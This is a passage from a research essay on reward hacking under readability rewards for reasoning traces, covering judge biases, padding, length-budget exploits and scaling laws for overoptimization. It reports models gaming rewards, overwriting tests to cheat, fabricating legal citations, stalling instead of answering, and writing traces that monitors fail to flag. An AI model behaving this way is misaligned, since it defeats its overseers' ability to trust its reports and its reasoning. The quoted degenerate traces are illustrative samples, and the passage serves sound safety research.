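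The models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. That preference is modest, but the prompted judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. This is the nearest evidence on whether restating the question or summarizing the preceding reasoning raises a score, since both make a text longer. It isn't a clean test of either, because the paper's example of a wordy answer about exercise also adds new details that a judge could reasonably value, such as 30 minutes of jogging a day and lower cortisol.

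*BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for judges' biases, reports a similar fault in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When it judges answers with its reasoning mode off, the model tends to overvalue verbose explanations compared with concise solutions that are equally correct. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that verbosity sways judges less when they reason before giving a verdict, so having the judge reason first should reduce the problem.

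For reasoning traces, the best evidence suggests that wordiness does not raise scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make the steps of mathematical solutions wordier without changing the mathematics. One step divided both sides of an equation by 4 to isolate *x*, and GPT-4o added an opening statement that this was being done "in order to solve for the variable x". The steps were scored by two process reward models, which rate correctness rather than readability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.01 with one model and by 0.03 with the other. A judge prompted to score readability might still reward the extra words.

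Announcing steps did raise the reward in one of their training runs. They trained a small policy on problems from the AIME contest, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The policy learned to give the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. This process reward model checks each step for errors and gives the trace the score of its worst step. Each further step could lower the score, so a single sentence with no mathematics is the safest response. An outcome reward would have given that response nothing. But a policy that must also reach the answer could still open every trace with the same sentence, because it contains no errors to penalize.

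Reasoning models may have a related weakness when they act as judges. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think about it" between two candidate answers, and the judges then chose the second answer more often. This suggests that words associated with careful thought can affect a verdict without any accompanying reasoning. However, the phrases were outside both answers, so the experiment does not show that including them in a trace would raise its score.

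The evidence on hedging is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared vague answers, which make many broad claims, with specific answers that make a few precise ones. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The researchers suggest that the people who produced the training data may have penalized vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A policy could get the same protection by hedging, since "this is probably around 20" is hard to fault.

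*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward models score caveats, which are closer to hedging than to vagueness. It used answers about law, policy and compliance that lawyers had drafted or revised. GPT-5-mini removed the appropriate caveats from each answer while keeping its length and structure. Six of the eight reward models preferred the version with caveats in 57% to 77% of pairs. The other two usually preferred the version without them, and one chose the caveats only 21% of the time. The caveats belonged in these answers, so a preference for them is mostly good judgement. The two exceptions show that cautious wording does not always raise a score, so a policy would have to learn which tone a particular judge favours.

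The evidence is strongest for uniform templates. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. But people liked lists too, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs in only about 15% of pairs. Numbered steps may really be easier to follow, so a readability reward should encourage some of this preference. It becomes a problem when the policy uses the same template whether or not it suits the task. A judge that grades one trace at a time cannot detect this repetition.

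In a second training run, Tiwari and colleagues used a different process reward model. The policy's average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, although its accuracy on the training problems never passed about 4%. When the researchers had the trained policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

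Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger model in the same series by only 0.02 on average. A scorer can therefore show little sensitivity to style under a few typical edits and still have biases that a policy will find over thousands of attempts. The same caution applies to the reassuring result on wordiness.

### Judges and predictable text

Judges are language models, and several studies find that they give higher scores to answers they can easily predict. If they do the same with reasoning traces, part of a judge's score will behave like a perplexity reward.

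Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had already chosen between two chatbots' answers. They measured each answer's perplexity under the judge model and compared the judge's choices with people's. Most judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, whether they had written the answer themselves made little difference to this preference. Many of the models are old and weak by current standards, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same tendency.

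Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar link in 9,312 judgments from four newer families of open models. Judges favored answers from their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, even though no judge graded its own output. Those answers were also more predictable to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for answers from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

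Predictability itself has a modest effect. Their coefficient implies that, in an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's support from 50% to about 54%. They measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer, so their result does not show that judges reward filler added later, which would lower the whole trace's perplexity.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judgments of answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and differences in log perplexity. Those differences therefore explain about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese at equal perplexity, so perplexity does not fully explain its preferences.

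Crude repetition lowers perplexity, but the judge used by Emmons and colleagues marked some traces down for it. Training against such a judge should therefore push a policy away from obvious loops and towards fluent filler, where each sentence is slightly different and none is plainly redundant. This is an inference from how the two scores work. If it is right, padding written for a judge may be harder to spot than padding written for a perplexity reward.

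### One problem, four traces

How many diagonals does an octagon have? The answer is 20, and all four of these traces end with it.

Terse:

> 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. 28 − 8 = 20.

Restating:

> We need to find how many diagonals an octagon has. An octagon has 8 corners, and a diagonal joins two corners that are not next to each other. First, let us count the pairs of corners. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of corners. So we have 28 pairs of corners. Next, let us take away the pairs that are sides. There are 8 sides, so 28 − 8 = 20. So we have 20 diagonals. To summarize, there are 28 pairs of corners, 8 of them are sides, and the remaining 20 are diagonals.

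Hedged:

> There seem to be about 28 ways to pair up the corners, although this may depend on how we count them. Some of these pairs are probably sides rather than diagonals, so it might make sense to leave those out. That would suggest a total of around 20, which appears reasonable.

Polished:

> A diagonal joins two corners of the octagon. With 8 corners, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways to choose two of them. A regular octagon is symmetrical, so its diagonals fall into matching groups around the centre. Counting these groups gives 20 diagonals.

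The polished trace never counts the groups or uses the 28, so a reader who did not already know the answer could not derive 20 from it.

The ratings below are illustrative. The per-token averages are assumptions about a typical reference model, and the grades come from a careful reading of the rubric, not from a real judge.

| Trace | Tokens (approx.) | Average cost (nats) | Perplexity | Legibility | Coverage |
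|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 14 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Restating | 115 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged | 57 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Polished | 53 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |

Under a per-token perplexity reward, the restating trace scores highest and the terse one lowest. The hedged trace scores only slightly higher than the terse one, because a hedge can be worded in many ways and the wording is hard for the reference model to predict. A policy that always used the same hedge would score better. The polished trace also outscores the terse one, even though its reasoning has a gap.

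The rubric gives a better ranking. The terse trace loses one point because it never explains what the numbers count, like the triangle example that omits the Pythagorean theorem. The hedged trace loses two because it does not show where 28 comes from or how many sides to subtract. If the prompt asked only about legibility, all four would get full marks and therefore the same reward.

Which trace training favors depends on whether the judge notices the missing step in the polished one. Suppose GRPO compares these four attempts on the sum of the two grades. If the judge notices the gap, the terse trace gets an advantage of +0.30 and the polished one gets −0.90, so training makes the terse kind more likely. If the judge fills in the missing step itself and gives the polished trace 4 for coverage, the terse trace drops to −0.30 and the polished one rises to +0.90, which reverses the direction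 of training for both.

Such mistakes are plausible. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports that shortcut reasoning, where the written steps do not match how the model reached its answer, is highly deceptive to models that monitor traces. The octagon case should be easier to catch than most, because the gap in the reasoning is visible in the text.

The restating trace earns its extra point with only two pieces of information, that 28 counts pairs of corners and that 8 of those pairs are sides. A trace of two sentences could contain both and get the same grades:

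> There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of corners. Of these, 8 are sides, so 28 − 8 = 20 are diagonals.

Good readability scores do not require padding, and there is some evidence of this from training. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) truncated a model's reasoning traces and rewarded the model when other models could continue them to the same answer. Its traces became shorter and more direct, and their legibility ratings rose. However, a model trained on the ratings themselves has no comparable reason to be brief.

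## What happened when training rewarded the form of the text?

No published study appears to have rewarded a reasoning trace for low perplexity under a fixed reference model, or for a high score from a judge of readability alone, and then reported how the text changed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes *NOVER*'s perplexity reward, but that reward and the one from Jiang and colleagues both score a reference answer rather than the trace. Developers may have run more direct experiments without publishing them.

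The available evidence comes from training runs that rewarded features related to readability, such as the language of the trace, its length, or how professional an answer looked. The most informative runs applied this reward to the trace and also rewarded correct answers. Runs that applied it only to the answer still show how a policy responds when a surface feature is rewarded, but they usually lacked the outcome reward that would restrain a reasoning model.

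### Rewards on the trace itself

In the best-known case, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1's outcome reward to stop the model from mixing languages. The added reward equals the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. According to DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025), this reward slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept it because it made the traces more readable.

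The proportion of words in the target language is an average, so padding can raise it, just as padding can lower perplexity. If the target is English and 10 of a trace's 100 words are Chinese, the trace scores 0.90. Adding 100 words of English filler would raise the score to 0.95. But translating the 10 words would raise it to the maximum of 1, leaving nothing to gain from padding. So although R1 is evidence that rewarding form can reduce accuracy somewhat, it provides little evidence about padding.

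*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment that is closer to training with a readability judge, but with the opposite aim. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics, rewarding both correct answers and reasoning that a judge model could *not* follow as mathematics. The experimenter tried two prompts for the judge, and in early runs the model exploited one but not the other. With the stricter prompt, the model produced no reasoning that was both illegible and useful in about 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens. Even the longest illegible runs performed far worse than very short legible ones.

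So a small model can learn to fool a judge of legibility, and whether it does can depend on the judge's prompt. This result is limited evidence about readability rewards, because the judge here rewarded unreadable reasoning. The policy had to abandon its usual style, and it needed a system prompt asking for unreadable reasoning to get started. Satisfying a judge that rewards clear prose is probably easier, since a policy only has to write more of what it already writes.

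*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a judge's score for the whole trace as a baseline for a reward that gives the judge a checklist. For the baseline, the judge picks one of five levels, from "very poor" to "excellent", which become scores from 2 to 10. The judge considers usefulness as well as coherence and consistency, so this is only partly a readability reward. The judge is instructed not to reward verbosity by itself, but also to consider whether the trace shows an understanding of the user's intent and identifies the relevant requirements. A policy could meet both of these criteria by restating the question.

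Rewards on the form of reasoning can also help. *TRACE* (2026) scores a trace by whether it contains the parts of a sound argument, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Its experiment trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's outputs). One received rewards for accuracy and length, and the other received the argument score as well. The second version performed better although its traces were no longer, which is evidence that verbosity does not explain the gain. However, the length reward encouraged both versions to write more than 30 sentences, far more than an easy question needs, and the comparison does not show how much of either version's text was filler.

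### Length targets

Length is a crude feature of form, and it is easy to see when a model exploits a reward based on it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the AI safety research programme SPAR, trained two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the readability of some of the resulting traces, but its ratings were never part of the reward.

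For the length experiments, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a large collection of mathematics problems. Each prompt stated a token budget. The reward combined a term for a correct answer with a penalty for going over or under the budget.

The first runs mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model still used around 270 tokens when the budget was 10. Its accuracy was 86.5% with that budget and 88.8% with the 500-token budget. With the larger budget it became wordier and occasionally invented a second problem to fill the space. One question was how many ways there are to choose from 3 plans for the first stage of a test and 5 for the second. The model reached 15 in its trace, then said it would solve "both problems". It worked through the first again and presented the token-budget instruction as "Problem 2". It said this problem seemed incomplete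 and gave the answer 15 again.

This padding came after the trace, in the part of the response a user would read. The budget covered the whole response, so the placement of the extra words didn't affect the reward. A readability reward computed only on the trace would give the policy a reason to put them in the trace.

A budget of 50 tokens on every problem did more damage. After around 30,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped doing useful computation in its trace and was adjusting its responses to hit 50 tokens exactly. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the question is by how many metres. B needs 25 seconds for the full distance, so B has covered 144 metres when A finishes, and the answer is 56. The model wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, and then:

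> The result is 14 meters. The answer is 14. The result is 14 meters.

Nothing in the trace leads to 14. Every sentence is short and grammatical, and the last is an exact copy that a reference model would find very easy to predict. A perplexity reward would probably be higher for this text than for a real derivation of the same length, and a judge asked only about legibility would find little to mark down. The trace received no outcome reward because its answer was wrong, but training had still led the policy to produce text like this.

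On long runs, even the reward on the training problems sometimes fell, so the policy was not simply raising its reward by trading accuracy for length. GRPO may be part of the reason, because it magnifies small differences in length among attempts that are equally right or equally wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation, but long runs went somewhat better when the reward ignored small misses, as expected if this explanation is right.

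The researchers also tried lowering the budgets gradually. By the end, responses averaged about 180 tokens and accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80% to 47%. The traces were generally legible, but many had become plans. For a question about which two whole numbers a function's root lies between, the model wrote in the trace that it would check the function's sign at different integers, but did so only after the trace had ended. A monitor that read only the trace would see a sensible outline but would miss the work itself.

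A reward that only counts tokens can produce unreadable filler. A commenter on the project described training Qwen3-4B, another small reasoning model, to forecast events on prediction markets. Its traces kept shrinking, so the commenter added a penalty for straying too far from a target length. A target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, left the reasoning normal. A target of 1,000 made it strange, and a target of 1,600, about the original length of the traces, produced complete gibberish. This is an informal account of runs whose logs the commenter had mostly deleted. If it is right, a readability reward would have suppressed the gibberish, but the length penalty would still have pushed the model to fill space, and fluent padding would have been the obvious way to do it.

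In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models, mainly a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, to answer questions about charts. One of several rewards was for responses between 150 and 400 tokens long. In some cases the models padded their responses with newline characters or repeated the same reasoning step several times. This usually began early in training, and it could cause a collapse from which the policy never recovered. Sinha and colleagues do not say how often it happened.

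To fix this, they gave half the length reward from 100 tokens and the full reward only above 150, so that the models lengthened their traces gradually. They also gave no reward to a response with more than five newlines in a row, which catches one kind of filler but not the repeated steps.

Another of their rewards measured how closely a trace resembled a reference trace for the same question, using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Adding this reward raised accuracy on all six test sets, from 63.9% to 77.6% on one and by about 1 to 3 points on the others. Generic filler would probably score low on this comparison, because the reference trace is about one particular chart. A perplexity score involves no such comparison, and neither does a readability judge that sees no reference solution.

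### Rewarding unlikely text

The SPAR project also gave the KL penalty a negative weight, which rewarded its models for moving away from the model they started from. This is close to the reverse of a perplexity reward. On grade-school word problems, the models often still solved the problem correctly in plain English but then added a long stretch of junk. In one response, the model found that a woman's activities took 8 hours, restated this several times, and then repeated an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens. In another, the model gave the right answer of 26 marbles and then printed the boxed answer over and over.

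The researchers suggest that adding text after the reasoning was the safest way to diverge, because changing the reasoning itself could have lost the reward for a correct answer. Padding for a perplexity reward would work the same way, but with predictable text instead of odd text. Repetition alone is poor evidence of which reward produced it, since in this experiment it appeared under a reward for *unlikely* text.

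Sampling temperature made a large difference. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with a weight of −0.05 often stayed fully legible after two passes through the data. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the policy sometimes produces, and these models rarely produced junk at a low temperature. A low temperature is unlikely to prevent padding, because models restate and double-check at ordinary temperatures without encouragement.

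Related runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for less predictable token choices. With the bonus and a high temperature of 1.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy held steady or rose while nonsense tokens spread through its responses. Some of the same tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs. On the grade-school problems, little nonsense appeared without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3. The steps that mattered remained readable between the stretches of nonsense, which the model seemed to have learned to ignore.

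Like the models in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, these were small and trained to write strangely. Neither project found models using unreadable text for useful reasoning. A policy can evidently change the form of its text without changing its reasoning much, and it could do the same under a readability reward.

### Surface features of answers

Studies that reward the final answer are less relevant to reasoning traces, but their measurements are often better. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to produce text that looked like legal writing. The reward depended on the response's length, number of citations and density of legal jargon. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks.

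| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when the model gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Of the citations it produced after training, 89.3% were structurally implausible, and many were slightly altered names of real landmark cases. Sahoo and Shenk take the last row of the table as a sign that the model could still reason and had learned to stall. The evidence for that is thin, because the percentages correspond to 160 correct answers out of 288 before training and 23 out of 35 afterwards. With only 35 answers, a rise of 10 points could easily be chance.

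Sahoo and Shenk also prove that withholding an answer is the best response to any surface reward that does not penalize it. An outcome reward does penalize it, so a reasoning model trained with both rewards should not collapse in this way. The result applies better to questions on which every attempt fails, because only the reward on form has any effect there.

One recent experiment did use a traditional readability formula, although it rewarded *harder* text. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The model wrote no reasoning trace. Its reward had terms for the number of checkable claims, the share of them that were true, and a judge's rating of the writing. In early runs, the model produced extremely simple statements instead of coherent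 prose. Wong and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

"He was born. He led. He died." has 7 one-syllable words in 3 sentences, so its grade level is −2.9. The penalty applied below grade 15 and grew as the text became simpler. A developer who wanted readable text would normally reward a low grade, but doing so here would have encouraged the failure Wong and colleagues were trying to stop.

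They then doubled the weight on the number of claims. Across ten runs, the model learned to pack its paragraphs with invented details, such as exact dates, award years and names of institutions, often in brackets. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Share of claims that were true | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
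| Judge's rating of the writing | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The judge's rating fell below its starting point even though it was part of the reward, because the extra claims raised the reward more than the worse writing lowered it. Grade levels of 25 to 30 were common in these runs. The formula could not discourage the long sentences, since its penalty was zero from grade 15 upwards. A perplexity reward should produce a different kind of padding, because invented dates are hard to predict and would usually raise perplexity. The type of padding depends on what the score counts, so a detector built for one type may miss another.

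Wong and colleagues also trained the same model to write code in a setting where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. A much larger judge model checked for cheating, and the reward fell when it found any. Among the cheating responses, the share with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without the judge and 29% with it. The share with labelled, printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's accuracy (about −0.03), so neither reliably fooled it. The judge was checking for cheating, not readability, but the runs suggest that a policy trained with a judge can drift towards more explanation even when the explanation helps very little.

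A trace can also become misleading when the reward doesn't score it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked three open reasoning models to keep their answers under a word limit and then rewarded them for exceeding it. The reward was based only on the answer's word count and used no readability formula. After 120 training steps, all three models exceeded the limit every time, and some answers were three times too long. In their traces, the models still mainly discussed how to stay within the limit.

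On a coding task with a similarly faulty reward, the traces in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Across these two tasks and a third, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. The word-limit traces were already readable and on topic, so a readability reward would probably have changed them little. It might have lengthened the two-word traces, but the model could have satisfied it by improving only the text.

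In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, using a lie detector to help decide which answer to prefer. They then trained chat models against those reward models and used GPT-4o to look for odd patterns in batches of answers. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, nearly every answer followed a template that opened with "Unfortunately", continued with a phrase such as "I must inform you", and then changed direction with "However".

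The truthful answers in this dataset often disclose bad news, so the opening may have become an easy way to signal honesty. Many of the answers that used it were truthful. GPT-4o could detect the pattern because it read the answers in batches. Llama models showed only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. The templates emerged even though the training held the KL divergence near a fixed target. None of these models wrote reasoning traces, and a learned reward model may have different weaknesses from a prompted judge.

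### Rewards based on likelihood

The oldest relevant experiments rewarded text directly for being probable under a language model. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and wrote no reasoning traces. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had two networks translate from French to German by way of English. When training rewarded only success at the task, the intermediate English drifted away from ordinary English. A reward for likelihood under a language model helped preserve its grammar. The best results came from adding a second reward that tied the sentences to images, which helped preserve their meaning.

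*The Summary Loop* (Laban and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to summarize news articles without example summaries. One reward measured how well a second model could fill in missing key words of the article after reading the summary, and another measured fluency as likelihood under a language model. A length limit prevented the summarizer from diluting difficult text with unlimited padding, and training penalized repetition. A reasoning model can usually write far more text, and a plain perplexity reward includes neither a length limit nor a repetition penalty.

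More recent training runs on reasoning have rewarded models for their own confidence, without checking the answer. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained models on several such signals, including low entropy. Base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved at reasoning early on, but their performance eventually fell below where it had started. These rewards use the policy's own probabilities, which change during training, whereas a perplexity reward uses a fixed reference model. They also lack an outcome reward, which would probably have delayed or prevented the decline. A short run could have ended before the decline appeared, so a short test of a readability reward could miss similar damage.

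## Why do overoptimization scaling results predict these exploits?

Few of the training runs above recorded how the target moved while the proxy rose. Other research has measured this closely, mostly for rewards on answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found a regular pattern in which the target improves at first, peaks, and then declines while the proxy keeps rising. If a readability score behaves like the proxies in that paper, training on it should make traces clearer at first and padded later.

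### Tracking the proxy and the target together

Human ratings are expensive to collect at every stage of an experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's score as the target. The gold model also chose between pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

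The researchers raised each proxy's score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, they measured how far the optimization had gone by

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, they calculated the divergence from $n$ alone, as $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

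Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

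With larger proxies, $b$ fell smoothly and the target peaked higher. More training data also helped, although the coefficients followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

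These curves are averages over many questions, and individual questions can look quite different. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the answer a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge) but a gold score of −0.34. With $n=30{,}000$, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

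### A worked example

Suppose that $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. These values are illustrative and don't come from any fitted model.

| Attempts ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

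The target peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2$, which is 4 nats or about 148 attempts. The first ten attempts bring 83% of the possible gain. At 1,000 attempts the target is past its peak but still far above its starting point, so a developer who compared only the beginning and the end would call the optimization a success.

With the same coefficients, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, or about 20, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats. This peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the best-of-$n$ peak from 4 to 6.25 nats and the reinforcement learning peak from about 400 to almost 3,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against comparing the two methods by that measure.

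### Why early gains are real and later ones are padding

A simple model of selection explains the shape of these curves. Suppose a readability score is the sum of how readable a trace really is and how much padding it contains. Training favours traces with a high total, whether it comes from readability or padding.

At the start, traces for the same question differ a lot in real readability. Suppose real readability contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 to the score and padding contributes 0.1. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, selecting for a higher score raises each in proportion to its variance. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so 80% of the early gain is real readability. Gao and colleagues prove this rule for a proxy that equals the target plus independent noise.

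Once traces name every quantity and give every step in plain words, readability can't improve much further, and attempts at the same question hardly differ in it. Suppose the standard deviation of readability drops to 0.02 while that of padding stays at 0.1. Readability then accounts for only 4% of any further gain, and padding accounts for the other 96%. GRPO won't slow down at this point, because it magnifies whatever differences remain.

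The target then falls or merely stops rising, depending on how badly padding hurts the reader. If each point of padding lowers the target by a quarter of a point, a one-point rise in the score raises the target by 0.75 early on and lowers it by 0.20 later. If padding doesn't hurt the reader, the target levels off.

Gao and colleagues think the target fell in their experiments mainly because optimization produces text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold for such text. Independent noise cannot explain the fall, because with noise alone the target would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. In their example, which is close to padding, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good in itself, and optimization will lengthen answers past the point where length helps. They report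 that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

They also describe a case where the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but adding length does not add information. Similarly, reasoning traces that explain their steps often repeat the question's wording, and a policy can learn to repeat the wording without explaining the steps.

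### When a KL penalty fails to protect the target

Padding can grow despite a KL penalty, as the formulas for a perplexity reward showed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the limits of KL penalties more generally. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error and ask whether a policy can earn a very high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

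Whether overoptimization leads to these exploits depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose the probability is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one text in a million. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead writes texts with errors above 100,000, and does so 0.01% of the time, it still gains at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.001 nats. The KL penalty is then almost zero, and there is almost no incentive to improve the other texts.

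With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the same trick with errors above 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and choosing more extreme errors doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets utility grow without bound.

They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for a text that one of the models would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model Llama 2 that a model writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama 2, while its average reward would rise by about 0.02.

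Both kinds of readability reward are bounded, since perplexity cannot go below 1 and a judge's grade cannot exceed its maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. However, their reassuring theorem does not cover readability rewards, because real readability also has an upper limit and padding is unlikely to be independent of it. Real readability could therefore still rise and then fall as optimization continues.

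Padding also requires a much smaller change in the policy than that adversarial text does, because the starting model already writes some padding. If 1% of its traces contain heavy padding, a policy that writes only such traces is 4.6 nats from the starting model, compared with about 1,340 nats for a policy that always writes the adversarial text.

### Later studies and language-model judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the result as another inverted U.

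Aouad and colleagues revise the original law to include the amount of data. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

In their model, answer quality follows a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many random draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations above the mean. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. They conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow with $\log M$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

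The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits could not be distinguished. All of these results come from selecting or reweighting sampled answers, so the revised law remains untested for policy training.

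Studies with language-model judges are more relevant to readability rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on judges that give a verdict without reasoning repeated the pattern from 2022. Their scores kept rising under the training judge but began to fall under a stronger one. Policies trained on judges that reason first earned very high scores from the stronger judge as well. However, a later paper on judge hacking attributes part of this success to adversarial answers, which may have exploited the stronger judge too.

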